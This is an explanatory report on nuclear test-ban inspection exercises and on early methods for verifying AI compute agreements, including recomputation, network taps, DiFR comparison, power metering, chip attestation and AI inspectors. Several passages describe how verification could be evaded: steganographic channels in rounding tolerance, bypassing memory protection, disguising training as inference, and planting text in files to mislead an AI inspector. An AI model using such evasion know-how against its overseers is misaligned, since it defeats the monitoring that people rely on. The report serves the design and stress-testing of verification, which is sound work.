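
The exercises showed that measuring argon is useful, but they did not make the method available. Argon may be the only gas left to find if inspectors arrive late. In 2008 inspectors saw only a demonstration. By 2014 the Chinese-funded system was working in a portable laboratory, and argon formed part of the case against Maridia, the fictional inspected state.

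The system still depended on a member state, and after the exercise the CTBTO had no field system of its own. It could send samples to laboratories elsewhere, but that takes time and gives the inspected state another chance to question who has handled them.

In late 2024, ten years after the Jordan exercise, the CTBTO signed a contract for a prototype that would both process and measure environmental samples. According to its annual report for 2025, the project was still in the design phase at the end of that year, although the builders had acquired most of the key parts. Summers and Bramnik therefore listed the field capability as "in development" for 2026. The organisation, which had previously borrowed a working system, was now specifying one it could own, but the new prototype was unlikely to be ready for the next full exercise.

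Aftershock monitoring developed faster than the portable argon laboratory. The organisation increased the number of stations from 30 to 50, improved the software and procedures, and then added data transmission. Much of the difference is probably because seismometers are commercial products with many other uses, while hardly anyone outside test-ban verification needs a portable argon laboratory.

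### A draft manual and inspectors on call

Inspectors also need agreed rules for carrying out a search. The operational manual sets these out, but in 2025 it was still a draft. Member states continued to negotiate it while the Secretariat kept one version unchanged for the 2026 exercise so that people could train with it. In November 2025, ten experts from eight countries made the first systematic comparison between this draft and the organisation's working procedures.

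Even once the manual is finished, the treaty's members must approve it and the list of inspection equipment at their first conference, which cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The Secretariat can therefore buy an instrument, train people to use it and take it to an exercise without knowing whether governments will allow it in a real inspection. The delay allows experience from exercises to improve the rules, but it also means an inspected state could dispute a technique when the team most needs it.

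The treaty provides for inspectors on call instead of a permanent inspectorate, because inspections would be rare. In 2025 the Secretariat had 96 people in its current training programme and another 140 on its roster, together representing 74 states. It ran refresher training and eight sessions at which 45 experts practised with the equipment. Such sessions can maintain individual skills but cannot replace the experience of running a whole inspection. After the 2014 exercise in Jordan, nobody had another chance to run one for 12 years, and many of those who learned from its mistakes have probably retired or changed jobs.

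### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The third exercise was meant to take place in Sri Lanka in 2025, a choice the member states had approved, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. In 2024 the organisation held a build-up exercise in Hungary with an inspection area of 382 square kilometres, according to a report on Scoop. Afterwards it improved its generators and power distribution and obtained more containers for loading equipment into cargo aircraft.

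On 2 January 2025 Sri Lankan officials met to discuss arrangements for hosting the exercise. The Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025) predicted hundreds of foreign visitors and more than €10 million in revenue. In February Sri Lanka told the CTBTO that it could not host the exercise. The CTBTO's annual report gives no reason.

The organisation had an alternative because Namibia had offered in 2022 to host an exercise. The Secretariat reviewed the offer and found the site still suitable, and in May 2025 member states told it to negotiate. Namibia's agreement became public that November. Losing a host had delayed the programme by about a year. The delay could have been much longer without Namibia's earlier offer, since planners need to survey the ground, write a scenario to fit it and arrange aircraft, customs and medical care.

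They used some of the extra time for another field test. In late 2025, 13 experts from seven states joined Slovak specialists in an area of caves in western Slovakia. The group tried resonance seismometry, which inspectors had not used in either earlier exercise, along with electrical measurements and active seismic surveys. With Chinese help, they also used a fibre-optic cable as a long line of vibration sensors, which was new to on-site inspection.

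The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 in the coastal Erongo region, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026)). Its base was in Swakopmund. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that teams had begun searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The N$150 million in his headline is perhaps US$8–10 million, close to the official figure for Jordan before adjusting for 12 years of inflation. Voluntary help again filled some gaps, with Canada agreeing to supply two gamma-ray imagers and contribute to shipping and staff costs.

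The planners wanted to test whether the organisation had kept its existing abilities as well as developed new ones. They expected 14 of the 17 techniques to be fully available, all except argon, resonance seismometry and drilling. Some of the 14 relied on contractors, who supplied the airborne magnetic equipment and the source for active seismic surveys.

The exercise was still under way in mid-November. Floyd told Chernenko that experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part. As in Jordan, specialists had placed evidence for the inspectors to find, and they used no nuclear material in the field. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gave 20 November as the closing date. The CTBTO appears to have published no evaluation by December 2026, so it is not yet clear which techniques the inspectors used or whether the sampling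 and equipment problems of 2014 recurred.

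## 2020 to 2026: Research and first pilots of AI verification

Researchers on AI verification have to guess which claims governments will one day want to check because they have no agreement to work from, whereas test-ban inspectors have a treaty text that lists the techniques they may use.

The field of AI verification began in 2020 with a paper on verifiable claims, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, England, that develops verification equipment. Researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks wrote the 2020 paper, which came out a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. They called on specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development checkable.

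Much of the work that followed was on paper, including three long surveys that set out the options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) described six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), proposed "digital perimeters" that would record the traffic of a whole group of machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was more doubtful about re-running an operator's work to check it, because this would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which it called "a tall order".

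The field has since become better organised. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants mostly agreed on what a first working product should include. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support the development of tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

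That letter showed demand for verification but did not settle which claims inspectors should check. Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims matter most. So has Lucid Computing, a start-up building a test site for verification methods, in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. At the IAEA, inspectors rank their needs before a laboratory starts work. AI verification has no inspectors yet, so its developers are choosing their own targets.

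The table shows how far each method had come by autumn 2026, using the stages from the beginning of this reference.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Whether recorded work matches the operator's declaration | Prototype: researchers have tested the comparison software, and a complete system is under construction |
| Secure network taps | What data entered and left a group of chips | Research: a detailed design exists |
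| Power and network metering | Roughly how much work the chips did, and of what kind | Research: a prototype is planned |
| Chip-based attestation | Which chip and which software are running | Commercial products exist, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a hostile state |
| Proof of memory erasure | Whether a machine still holds hidden data | Research: first experiments |
| AI inspectors | Whether the work broke a rule | Research: demonstrations |
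| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a calculation is correct, without seeing the data | Research: demonstrations on fairly small models |

None of them appears to have completed a field trial in a working data centre.

### Recomputation step by step

Recomputation means re-running a sample of recorded AI work to check that it was what the operator declared. Suppose a company declares that a group of chips only runs one approved language model to answer customers' requests. Running a finished model in this way is called inference, as opposed to training, which creates or changes the model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how a foreign verifier could check the claim without seeing the customers' data:

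1. **Declaration.** The company keeps a list of what the chips did and when, including the model, software and settings for each piece of work.
2. **Network tap.** A device on each cable between the chips and the outside world copies everything that passes, including the requests and the model's answers.
3. **Commitment.** The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint. Only the hashes go to the verifier, who cannot work out the traffic from them. The company stores the traffic itself. It cannot rewrite the record later, because altered data would have a different hash.
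4. **Random selection.** The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, perhaps months afterwards.
5. **Re-running.** The company puts the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. These confirm that the traffic fits the hashes, then run the declared model on the same requests.
6. **Comparison.** The computers compare the new answers with the recorded ones and report only whether the record passed.

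If the company cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A difference between the answers is harder to interpret, because it could come from a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, but leaves the procedure for others to work out.

The position of the tap affects how much data it has to handle. Chips inside a cluster exchange a lot of data, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps that carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Traffic to and from the outside world is much lighter. When a model sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each. A data centre that produced a million tokens a second would therefore send out about 200 megabytes a second, or 17 terabytes a day,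 which its operator could afford to store. The real figure could be much higher, because Cankaya lists the amount of other traffic at this boundary as an open question.

Both sides also have to trust the tap. The company fears that the tap could leak secrets to the verifier, and the verifier fears that the company could send hidden messages past it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple optical part that splits the light in the outgoing fibre. The company then sees exactly what the verifier receives and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. To address the verifier's concern, the tap overwrites the parts of each message where the company could hide information, such as certain addressing numbers. It fills them with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither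 can choose them.

Nobody had built this device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Network taps are ordinary products that stock exchanges and telephone companies already use. The protections against a hostile owner are new, and Cankaya writes that engineers and a red team still need to test them. The tap is useless if a cable bypasses it, so the design relies on guards, cameras and physical inspection.

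### Comparing answers that do not quite match

If the company and the verifier run the same model on the same request, they can get different answers even when both are honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. In one experiment, researchers put the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

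Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to distinguish these harmless differences from real ones. A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. The software then adds some random noise, *g*, and picks the token with the highest total:

total = ℓ + *T* × *g*

*T* is a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice. The computer generates the noise from a starting number called a seed, so if the company and the verifier use the same seed, they add exactly the same noise. Only rounding should then make their choices differ.

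The verifier calculates its own totals and measures the gap between the token it would have chosen and the one the company reported:

gap = total of the verifier's token − total of the company's token

When the tokens match, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's two best tokens have totals of 9.41 and 9.40, and the company reported the second. Rounding could easily have swapped them, but it would be a poor explanation if the reported token had a total of only 6.00. The software limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

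Checking an answer also takes less computing time than producing it. The company's chips had to write the answer one token at a time, but the verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it together, which is often three to five times faster per token. The company doesn't have to do any extra computing.

#### The experiment

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three openly available models, two with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and one with 30 billion. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in each of nine set-ups, with up to 512 tokens per answer, or about a million tokens per set-up. One set-up was the reference. Four were legitimate variations, on Nvidia's A100 or H200 chips and with different software or ways of dividing the work. The other four each contained one deliberate error.

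The table gives the approximate number of tokens the method needed to detect each error almost perfectly in the two smaller models.

| Deliberate error | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| The model's numbers stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but lowers quality | 100–500 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
| The model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand |

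More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. With some of the smaller errors, over 95 per cent still matched, which is why the verifier needs so many tokens. The largest model was harder to check. When the researchers accepted honest results from several types of chip, the basic method could not reliably detect the small change in temperature. It could when the company and the verifier used the same chips and software. An international verifier may therefore need to stock whatever hardware the inspected company uses.

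One honest variation, running the largest model with a second widely used software package, gave results about as far from the reference as the 8-bit error did. The researchers left these runs out of their main results. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate whether such a difference is acceptable.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing the model's internal calculations. The company saves a compressed summary of the numbers inside the model, and the verifier compares it with its own. This method detected the 4-bit error from two tokens and used 25 to 75 per cent less data than an earlier technique. However, the company has to change its software to save the summaries. The summaries also show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated it.

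The test was adversarial only in a limited way. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a faulty model so that its average results looked normal, which defeated a simpler statistical check but not the new method. The other errors were the kind a careless or cost-cutting company might make. Nobody tried to hide a forbidden training run. The method's inventors did the testing themselves, although they published their code so that others could repeat the tests.

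### How many records to check

The verifier cannot re-run everything, so it checks records at random. The chance of finding at least one false record follows the same formula as the chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant through random air samples, with the share of false records replacing the share of land affected.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that misreported one record in 1,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so larger data centres need proportionally less checking.

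The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the verifier needs about 6,400 checks instead of 3,200 for the same confidence. False alarms are a worse problem. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms and only about three real detections, and the verifier would have to investigate all of them to identify the real ones.

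A treaty would need a much lower error rate. Proving a low rate takes many error-free samples, as it does with the IAEA's blank swipes. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The honest test data in this experiment is enough for only several thousand separate samples of 300 tokens, but anyone with the right chips could quickly generate the rest.

Exact recomputation would avoid most of these false alarms. Cankaya argues that the verifier can reproduce the company's rounding if it knows the type of chip, the model, the software, how the company divided the work between chips, and how many requests each chip was processing at once. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the company can record it as a single number. His proof-of-concept software reproduces the rounding for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but he has not optimised it for speed,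 and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

Requiring an exact match would also make it harder for a company to smuggle information out. If the verifier accepts answers that are slightly off, the company can use the differences to hide information. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that existing prototypes leave enough room for a determined developer to work around some limits on training. It suggests reducing the room for hidden information to less than 0.01 per cent.

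All these results concern inference. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya advised starting with inference because methods for checking training are not ready. The chips in a training run exchange far more data, and the run may occupy a whole data centre, so the verifier would have to tap much faster connections or monitor a much larger group of machines. Until methods for checking training are ready, he suggested, inspectors could examine models after training.

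### Re-running secret work

The computers that re-run the work have to handle the company's most valuable data, including its models. The company will not want this data on the verifier's machines, and the verifier will not trust a result from the company's machines. Cankaya does not expect the two sides to agree on a chip they can both trust. He writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear weapons, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

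He proposes at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data inside the company's building and have no other connection to the outside. They release a result only if they agree on it, and the result contains as little information as possible. Within each set, a simple, secure computer sends the calculation to a fast AI chip without the answer the company claimed. A tampered chip would be unable to copy that answer and could pass only by doing the calculation.

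Even this arrangement could leak information, because the verifier's computer could deliberately disagree with the others, and each disagreement would pass on one bit. The two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate before they investigate. They would also have to decide who installs the machines, who supplies the electricity and who may enter the room. Nobody has yet shown that the whole arrangement works.

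#### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the shared computers. Such a proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used, so the verifier would not need to put a machine near the company's models.

The obstacle is the computing that such proofs need. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Cankaya, that proof covered a text of 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. The 803-second figure is probably the better guide, because the verifier already has the finished answer and one pass should be enough to check it. At that speed, 30 chips could run 3,200 checks in about a day.

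That would be affordable, but today's leading models are much larger. These proofs also use whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of ordinary AI chips and the rounding problem returns. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that proofs of training are achievable even for the most advanced models. They also state that no technical means of verifying training yet exists, which is why current rules depend on companies' own reports.

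### Other ways to check

#### Power and network metering

Recomputation checks only the work that a company has recorded. To detect unrecorded work, a verifier could measure how much electricity the chips used or how much data passed between them. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the data that several such groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

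Meters are attractive because they reveal little about a company's secrets, but they are imprecise. Lucid Computing aims to estimate the work done by H100 chips from their power use with an error of at most 10 per cent, but has not reported reaching that target. On 100,000 chips, an error of 10 per cent could hide the work of about 10,000. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with large stores of plutonium. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a stricter standard, under which inspectors would account for more than 95 per cent of all computing. Power readings with a 10 per cent error could not meet that standard alone.

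#### Chip-based attestation

Many modern processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software they are running. Inspectors could use attestations to check that a server has loaded the approved model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip, which would issue "receipts" recording what data the chip processed and how. Inspectors could then follow the receipts from the training data to the finished model.

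Attestation is the most commercially mature of these methods, because cloud companies already use it to reassure customers. Those customers usually worry about a dishonest employee or a hacker, but an inspector has to guard against the building's owner, who has physical access to the servers. KU Leuven researchers showed that someone with such access could bypass the memory protection in current Intel and AMD chips with cheap equipment. New chips designed for verification might resist such attacks better, but they would take years to reach data centres, and each side could still suspect the other of interfering with their manufacture.

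#### Proof of memory erasure

A company might keep a forbidden model in the memory of its chips while appearing to do only approved work. To rule this out, the verifier can send the machine enough random numbers to fill its memory and then ask for them back. A machine that returns them all correctly has no room for anything else. The numbers also have to come back quickly, because otherwise the machine could be fetching them from somewhere else.

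Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes first experiments on a tray of H200 chips. An early difficulty was that users cannot see the details of the chips' memory, which makes it hard to confirm that a program has filled all of it. A small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. Amodo wants the whole wipe to take minutes instead of hours or days.

Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping memory every few minutes, so that a developer could not finish copying a newly trained model to the machines that would use it. If Cankaya's estimates are right, wiping memory that often is not yet practical. Occasional wipes could still be useful, for example when chips change from one approved task to another.

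#### AI inspectors

Some rules concern what a model is used for. A government might want to know whether an approved model helped with fraud, which re-running the model would not show. Human inspectors who read the records would learn customers' secrets and could not keep up with the volume. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

An AI model could read the records inside isolated computers and report only a verdict. In a demonstration, Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude a record of a machine's power use, memory, temperature and other readings. Claude had to decide whether the machine was training or running a model, and roughly how large the model was. It returned a verdict, its confidence and the readings it had relied on. In another system, called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure"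 or "error", which limits how much it can reveal about the files.

Cankaya reports no error rates for either system. An inspected company might also plant text in its files to influence the AI inspector's verdict. Human inspectors can be misled too, but if every data centre used the same AI inspector, a trick that worked at one data centre might work at all of them.

### Amodo's pilot on H200 chips

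Amodo is trying to combine several of these components in a pilot meant to check inference, using network taps and the DiFR software on a rack of H200 chips. The company is also working on supporting techniques, including hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory.

In the summer of 2026 Amodo was still building the pilot, and appears to have published no results from the complete system by early September. Published tests cover only separate parts of the system. Karvonen and colleagues tested the comparison method in 2025 by generating answers on various chips and checking them afterwards. Their test did not include a tap, commitments or a verifier choosing records at random. The pilot could show whether the parts work together and how often a dropped packet or a software update produces a false alarm.

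In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, suggested that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could review the pilot. Its staff, he added, could try to disguise training as inference. That would be a much harder test than any in the DiFR experiment, but he did not report that the institute had agreed.

### Lucid's H100 testbed

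Lucid's project is designed around attacks on verification methods. Its testbed is real AI hardware set aside for building and attacking these methods, located in a government-funded European research institute that Lucid does not name. The first version uses two servers with eight H100 chips each, which keep doing their normal work while Lucid tests its equipment on them. Lucid wants to check claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded.

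A separate secure board starts before each server, checks the server's basic software and signs its power readings. The processors attest to which model they have loaded, and a programmable network card monitors and limits traffic. Another computer in the cluster compares all these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. This first version stores measurements of the traffic but never its full contents, so it lacks the record needed for recomputation. Lucid also intends to develop recomputation for its partners' clusters.

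The host institute runs the red team and decides how to attack the system. Lucid builds and repairs the equipment but does not see the test plan in advance. The planned attacks include false chip identities, falsified power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Before testing begins, the two sides are to agree on rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes.

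This resembles the IAEA's practice of having a different national programme look for ways to cheat a device, but it is stronger in one respect because the results will be public. However, Lucid chose the claims and proposed the targets for success. Besides the 10 per cent limit on power errors, the targets are to detect chips moved without permission, detect traffic above an agreed limit and fix all serious security faults the tests reveal. A system could meet all of these targets and still miss a violation that nobody had thought to include in them.

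Within 18 months, Lucid Computing aims to have a system that has been attacked and repaired. By early September 2026 it had published a plan but apparently no results. It acknowledges that 16 chips are far short of the scale of a leading data centre, that nobody has solved how to scale up to 100,000, and that the method cannot reveal chips an operator has not declared. Separately, Lucid offers other researchers free use of a test cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they find. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes space there for testing power, network and physical checks, but does not guarantee any AI chips.

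The project addresses a gap that Amodo had identified. Lucid relays the grades from Amodo's progress report on the technology. According to those grades, the mathematical methods had made significant progress, but the security of the computers that re-run the work, the installation of network taps, and physical security and audits were all "not on track". Red-team testing of recomputation had not started. IAEA equipment followed a similar pattern, with most of the delay coming after somebody had shown that the basic technology worked.

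### The size of the field

So few people work in this field that estimates of their number depend heavily on whom one counts. In August 2026 Milton estimated that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on the technology for international agreements was less than £15 million, perhaps only £5–10 million. Low estimates make a new investment look more important, and Milton was asking the British government to invest in a field where his own company works, which he openly described as "talking our own book".

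The Institute for Progress reportedly gave a looser count of barely 50 people the same month. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes policy researchers and people who work on AI verification part-time. The institute also wants more public spending, and has recommended a consortium, testbeds and prizes for the field.

If Milton's upper figure is correct, the field has spent at most about £2.5 million a year since 2020. Britain alone recently gave about £1.7 million a year in safeguards support to the IAEA, whose inspectorate already had staff, laboratories and legal powers.

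The field is so small that few people can check each other's work independently. Luke Marks, for example, co-authored both the DiFR experiment and the design for the secure network tap. Amodo is building its pilot using DiFR, and Lucid uses Amodo's grades to explain why its own testbed is needed.

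## Funding, testing and adoption stages for an AI verification body

None of the AI methods appears to have completed a field trial, so the best evidence of how long the later stages take comes from nuclear verification. The table gives approximate times for methods described earlier.

| Method | Development and trials | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide seismic network | 20 years, from 1976 to the treaty of 1996 | Over 3 years until the CTBTO's own centre took over |
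| Swipe sampling | 4 years, from Iraq in 1991 to the Board's approval in 1995 | About 3 years until routine inspections included it |
| Tomography of spent fuel | 13 years, from the start of a full prototype in 2004 to approval in 2017 | Largest planned use not begun almost 8 years later |
| Radioactive xenon detectors | About 5 years, from 1999 to installation at a German station in 2004 | Almost 10 years until certification |
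| Wide-area sampling | A three-year study and an initial trial | Apparently no approval 29 years after it entered the IAEA's legal texts |

Swipe sampling moved fastest, helped by existing instruments, political support after Iraq and access agreements that states had signed years before. AI verification has no such agreements, so international inspectors currently have no right to enter data centres.

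Testing AI verification methods should be quicker than testing nuclear ones was. The tomography team found very few fuel assemblies with missing rods to test on, and nobody can set off a nuclear explosion to train test-ban inspectors. A red team can stage a forbidden training run on a few dozen chips without harming anyone, then try again the next day with a different way of hiding it. Much of the equipment is ordinary commercial hardware, and engineers can send corrected software to every test site within minutes.

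The stages that depend on buildings and people will be harder to shorten, because somebody still has to negotiate access, fit taps to real cables, train inspectors and persuade governments to accept the results. But data centres replace their chips every few years, so if a method took as long as tomography did, the chips it was designed for would probably be gone before anyone approved it.

AI verification may be needed before a new method can be approved. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Those forecasts may be wrong, but a method that began development now and moved as fast as swipe sampling did would not be approved until about 2030. Governments could save some of that time by overlapping the stages, as the IAEA did with its clean laboratory. They could draft access rules and train inspectors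 while engineers were still testing the equipment, though they would risk wasting the money spent on that work if the method failed.

### Where the money could come from

Assessed dues are the best way to pay for routine use, because trained staff and spare parts cost money every year, whether or not a donor is interested. But only an organisation with members can collect dues, so they cannot pay for research before there is an agreement. They also give the largest contributors power over the organisation. Under the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If an AI body used the same scale, the two countries with the most to inspect would provide more than two-fifths of its income, and either could severely disrupt its work by paying late.

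Voluntary national programmes can start immediately, as Project Vela did before there was a test ban to verify. But the sponsoring government chooses which problems to study, and its rivals may distrust the results. The IAEA faced this risk when American laboratories did much of the analysis in its sampling trials. Several national programmes that look for weaknesses in one another's designs would be more convincing than one large programme.

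Philanthropists can move faster than either. A foundation can pay for a prize or a few engineers within months, and it can back an idea that no ministry wants. But it cannot get inspectors into a data centre, and its trustees may lose interest in a method long before it has been maintained for ten years.

Companies can give hardware, computing time or staff instead of money, and these gifts can be large. For Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, the government put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds the two amounts and describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million. Companies set the price of their own credits, so the total does not show what the credits cost them to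 provide.

Gifts like these are more awkward for a verification body, because the donors would include the companies it inspects. The body could reduce this conflict of interest by taking ownership of donated chips before testing starts. Donors should also have no say in which attacks the red team tries and no power to delay publication of the results.

#### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP has made the fullest funding proposal, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's office for testing AI models, would lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. IFP argues that no organisation is currently responsible for making sure verification methods are ready when governments need them. The consortium would decide which claims to check and by when, which would supply the formal statement of needs that AI verification lacks. It would also give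 grants to engineers and advise diplomats on what an agreement could realistically verify.

IFP thinks philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but it gives three reasons for involving the government. Rival companies may not cooperate closely without government leadership. Officials also know better than engineers which checks an international agreement would require, and involving them from the start would make the results more credible. The drawback of running the consortium jointly with industry is that companies would help choose the claims that inspectors later judge them on.

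Hardware would be one of the main costs. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a rack more than $3 million. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. One cluster could therefore cost more than the whole field has spent to date, which Milton puts at no more than £15 million. IFP wants AI companies and the owners of large data centres to donate much of the equipment for these testbeds. Teams from government, industry and charities could then use them to build verification devices and try to break them.

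The plan would offer small prizes to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as working out from a chip's power readings whether it is training a model, or making cryptographic proofs faster. These prizes would need no donated hardware. The plan also includes a larger contest, which would give selected teams their own computers and reward them for cheating on practice agreements. American law already lets federal agencies run prize competitions with private money.

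After the contests, the consortium would coordinate building a data centre where all parts of the system worked together, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat the system. IFP expects this to take several pilot projects. The breakdowns of the early xenon detectors showed that a system can fail even when its components are good.

The US military research agency DARPA would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science through a separate programme. IFP cites Vela as DARPA's precedent and says it was meant to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Vela began four years before that treaty, so it is a better precedent for research done without an agreement in place.

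Some of this work could be useful even without a treaty. IFP suggests that companies could use the methods to prove to one another that they had not trained their models on certain dangerous biological data. Such commercial demand might keep engineers employed during treaty negotiations, much as earthquake research gave Vela's seismometers a second use. But it might also favour designs that, like today's chip attestation, offer little protection against the owner of the building where the chips are housed.

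#### Milton's case for a British team

Milton, whose company builds verification equipment, proposes a new team inside Britain's AI Security Institute. He argues that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, because fewer than three verification projects in the world have more than five full-time staff. The team would do its own research, make grants to outside groups and ask AI companies which projects they most want finished. It would also host experiments with other governments, ideally in 2027.

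Britain has some relevant strengths. Its National Cyber Security Centre has the experience with state-level attacks that a serious red team needs. Milton suggests using the national supercomputer Isambard and data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones as test sites, much as British officials once practised chemical weapons inspections at their own sensitive sites. Britain also has few leading AI developers to protect. But it is a close American ally, so China might not accept it as a neutral host.

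The money for a small team seems to be available. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, 12 times the cost of Milton's project. Some press reports gave the wrong currency, including *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), which put the increase at 120 million euros. The Treasury's entry for the institute gives no period and no new total, so the increase cannot be converted into a yearly budget. The entry mentions testing AI systems and developing technical standards, but not checking international agreements.

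In the United States, IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, and it reports that the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50–100 million. Both figures are proposals, not CAISI's budget. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up CAISI under its earlier name. Even the recommended sum would mostly support work other than verification, such as testing models and advising officials on their risks.

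### Five gates for testing

A verification method that works in its inventors' laboratory must also work when people try to defeat it. One reasonable sequence has five gates, and a method that fails one goes back for repair.

| Gate | Who runs the test | What the method must show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Its developers, then a second laboratory | How often it misses false records and rejects true ones |
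| Red team | Outsiders who gain by breaking it | No known attack still works after repairs |
| Mock agreement | Several teams, each with its own cluster | Rules and equipment together catch cheats and clear honest teams |
| Joint trial | Engineers from rival governments | Both sides accept the equipment and the result |
| Operating data centre | Ordinary inspectors and the centre's staff | Reliable work for a year, with little disruption |

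Lucid's testbed covers part of the second gate, and IFP's larger contest would cover the third. Judges would choose the best proposed systems and give each team a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough to run very roughly 700 H100 chips. The teams would do real AI work under a series of mock agreements. One prize would go to a team that broke an agreement without being caught, and another to a team that proved someone else had broken one.

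These prizes would produce plenty of violations, but perhaps too few honest teams. The Jordan exercise had a similar gap, since its only inspected state was guilty. The organisers could fix this by secretly paying some teams to obey the rules in each round, then counting how many were wrongly accused by other teams. They would also learn whether an honest team could show that it had complied without revealing its secrets.

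For a joint trial, rival governments would first need hardware that both can legally use. Nvidia's H200 is a possible choice because it is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Amodo's pilot also uses it. The two sides could begin with an openly available model, so that neither has to use its best models in the trial. They should agree in advance which results to publish, because in 1988 the American and Soviet governments withheld the figures that outsiders needed to compare their methods.

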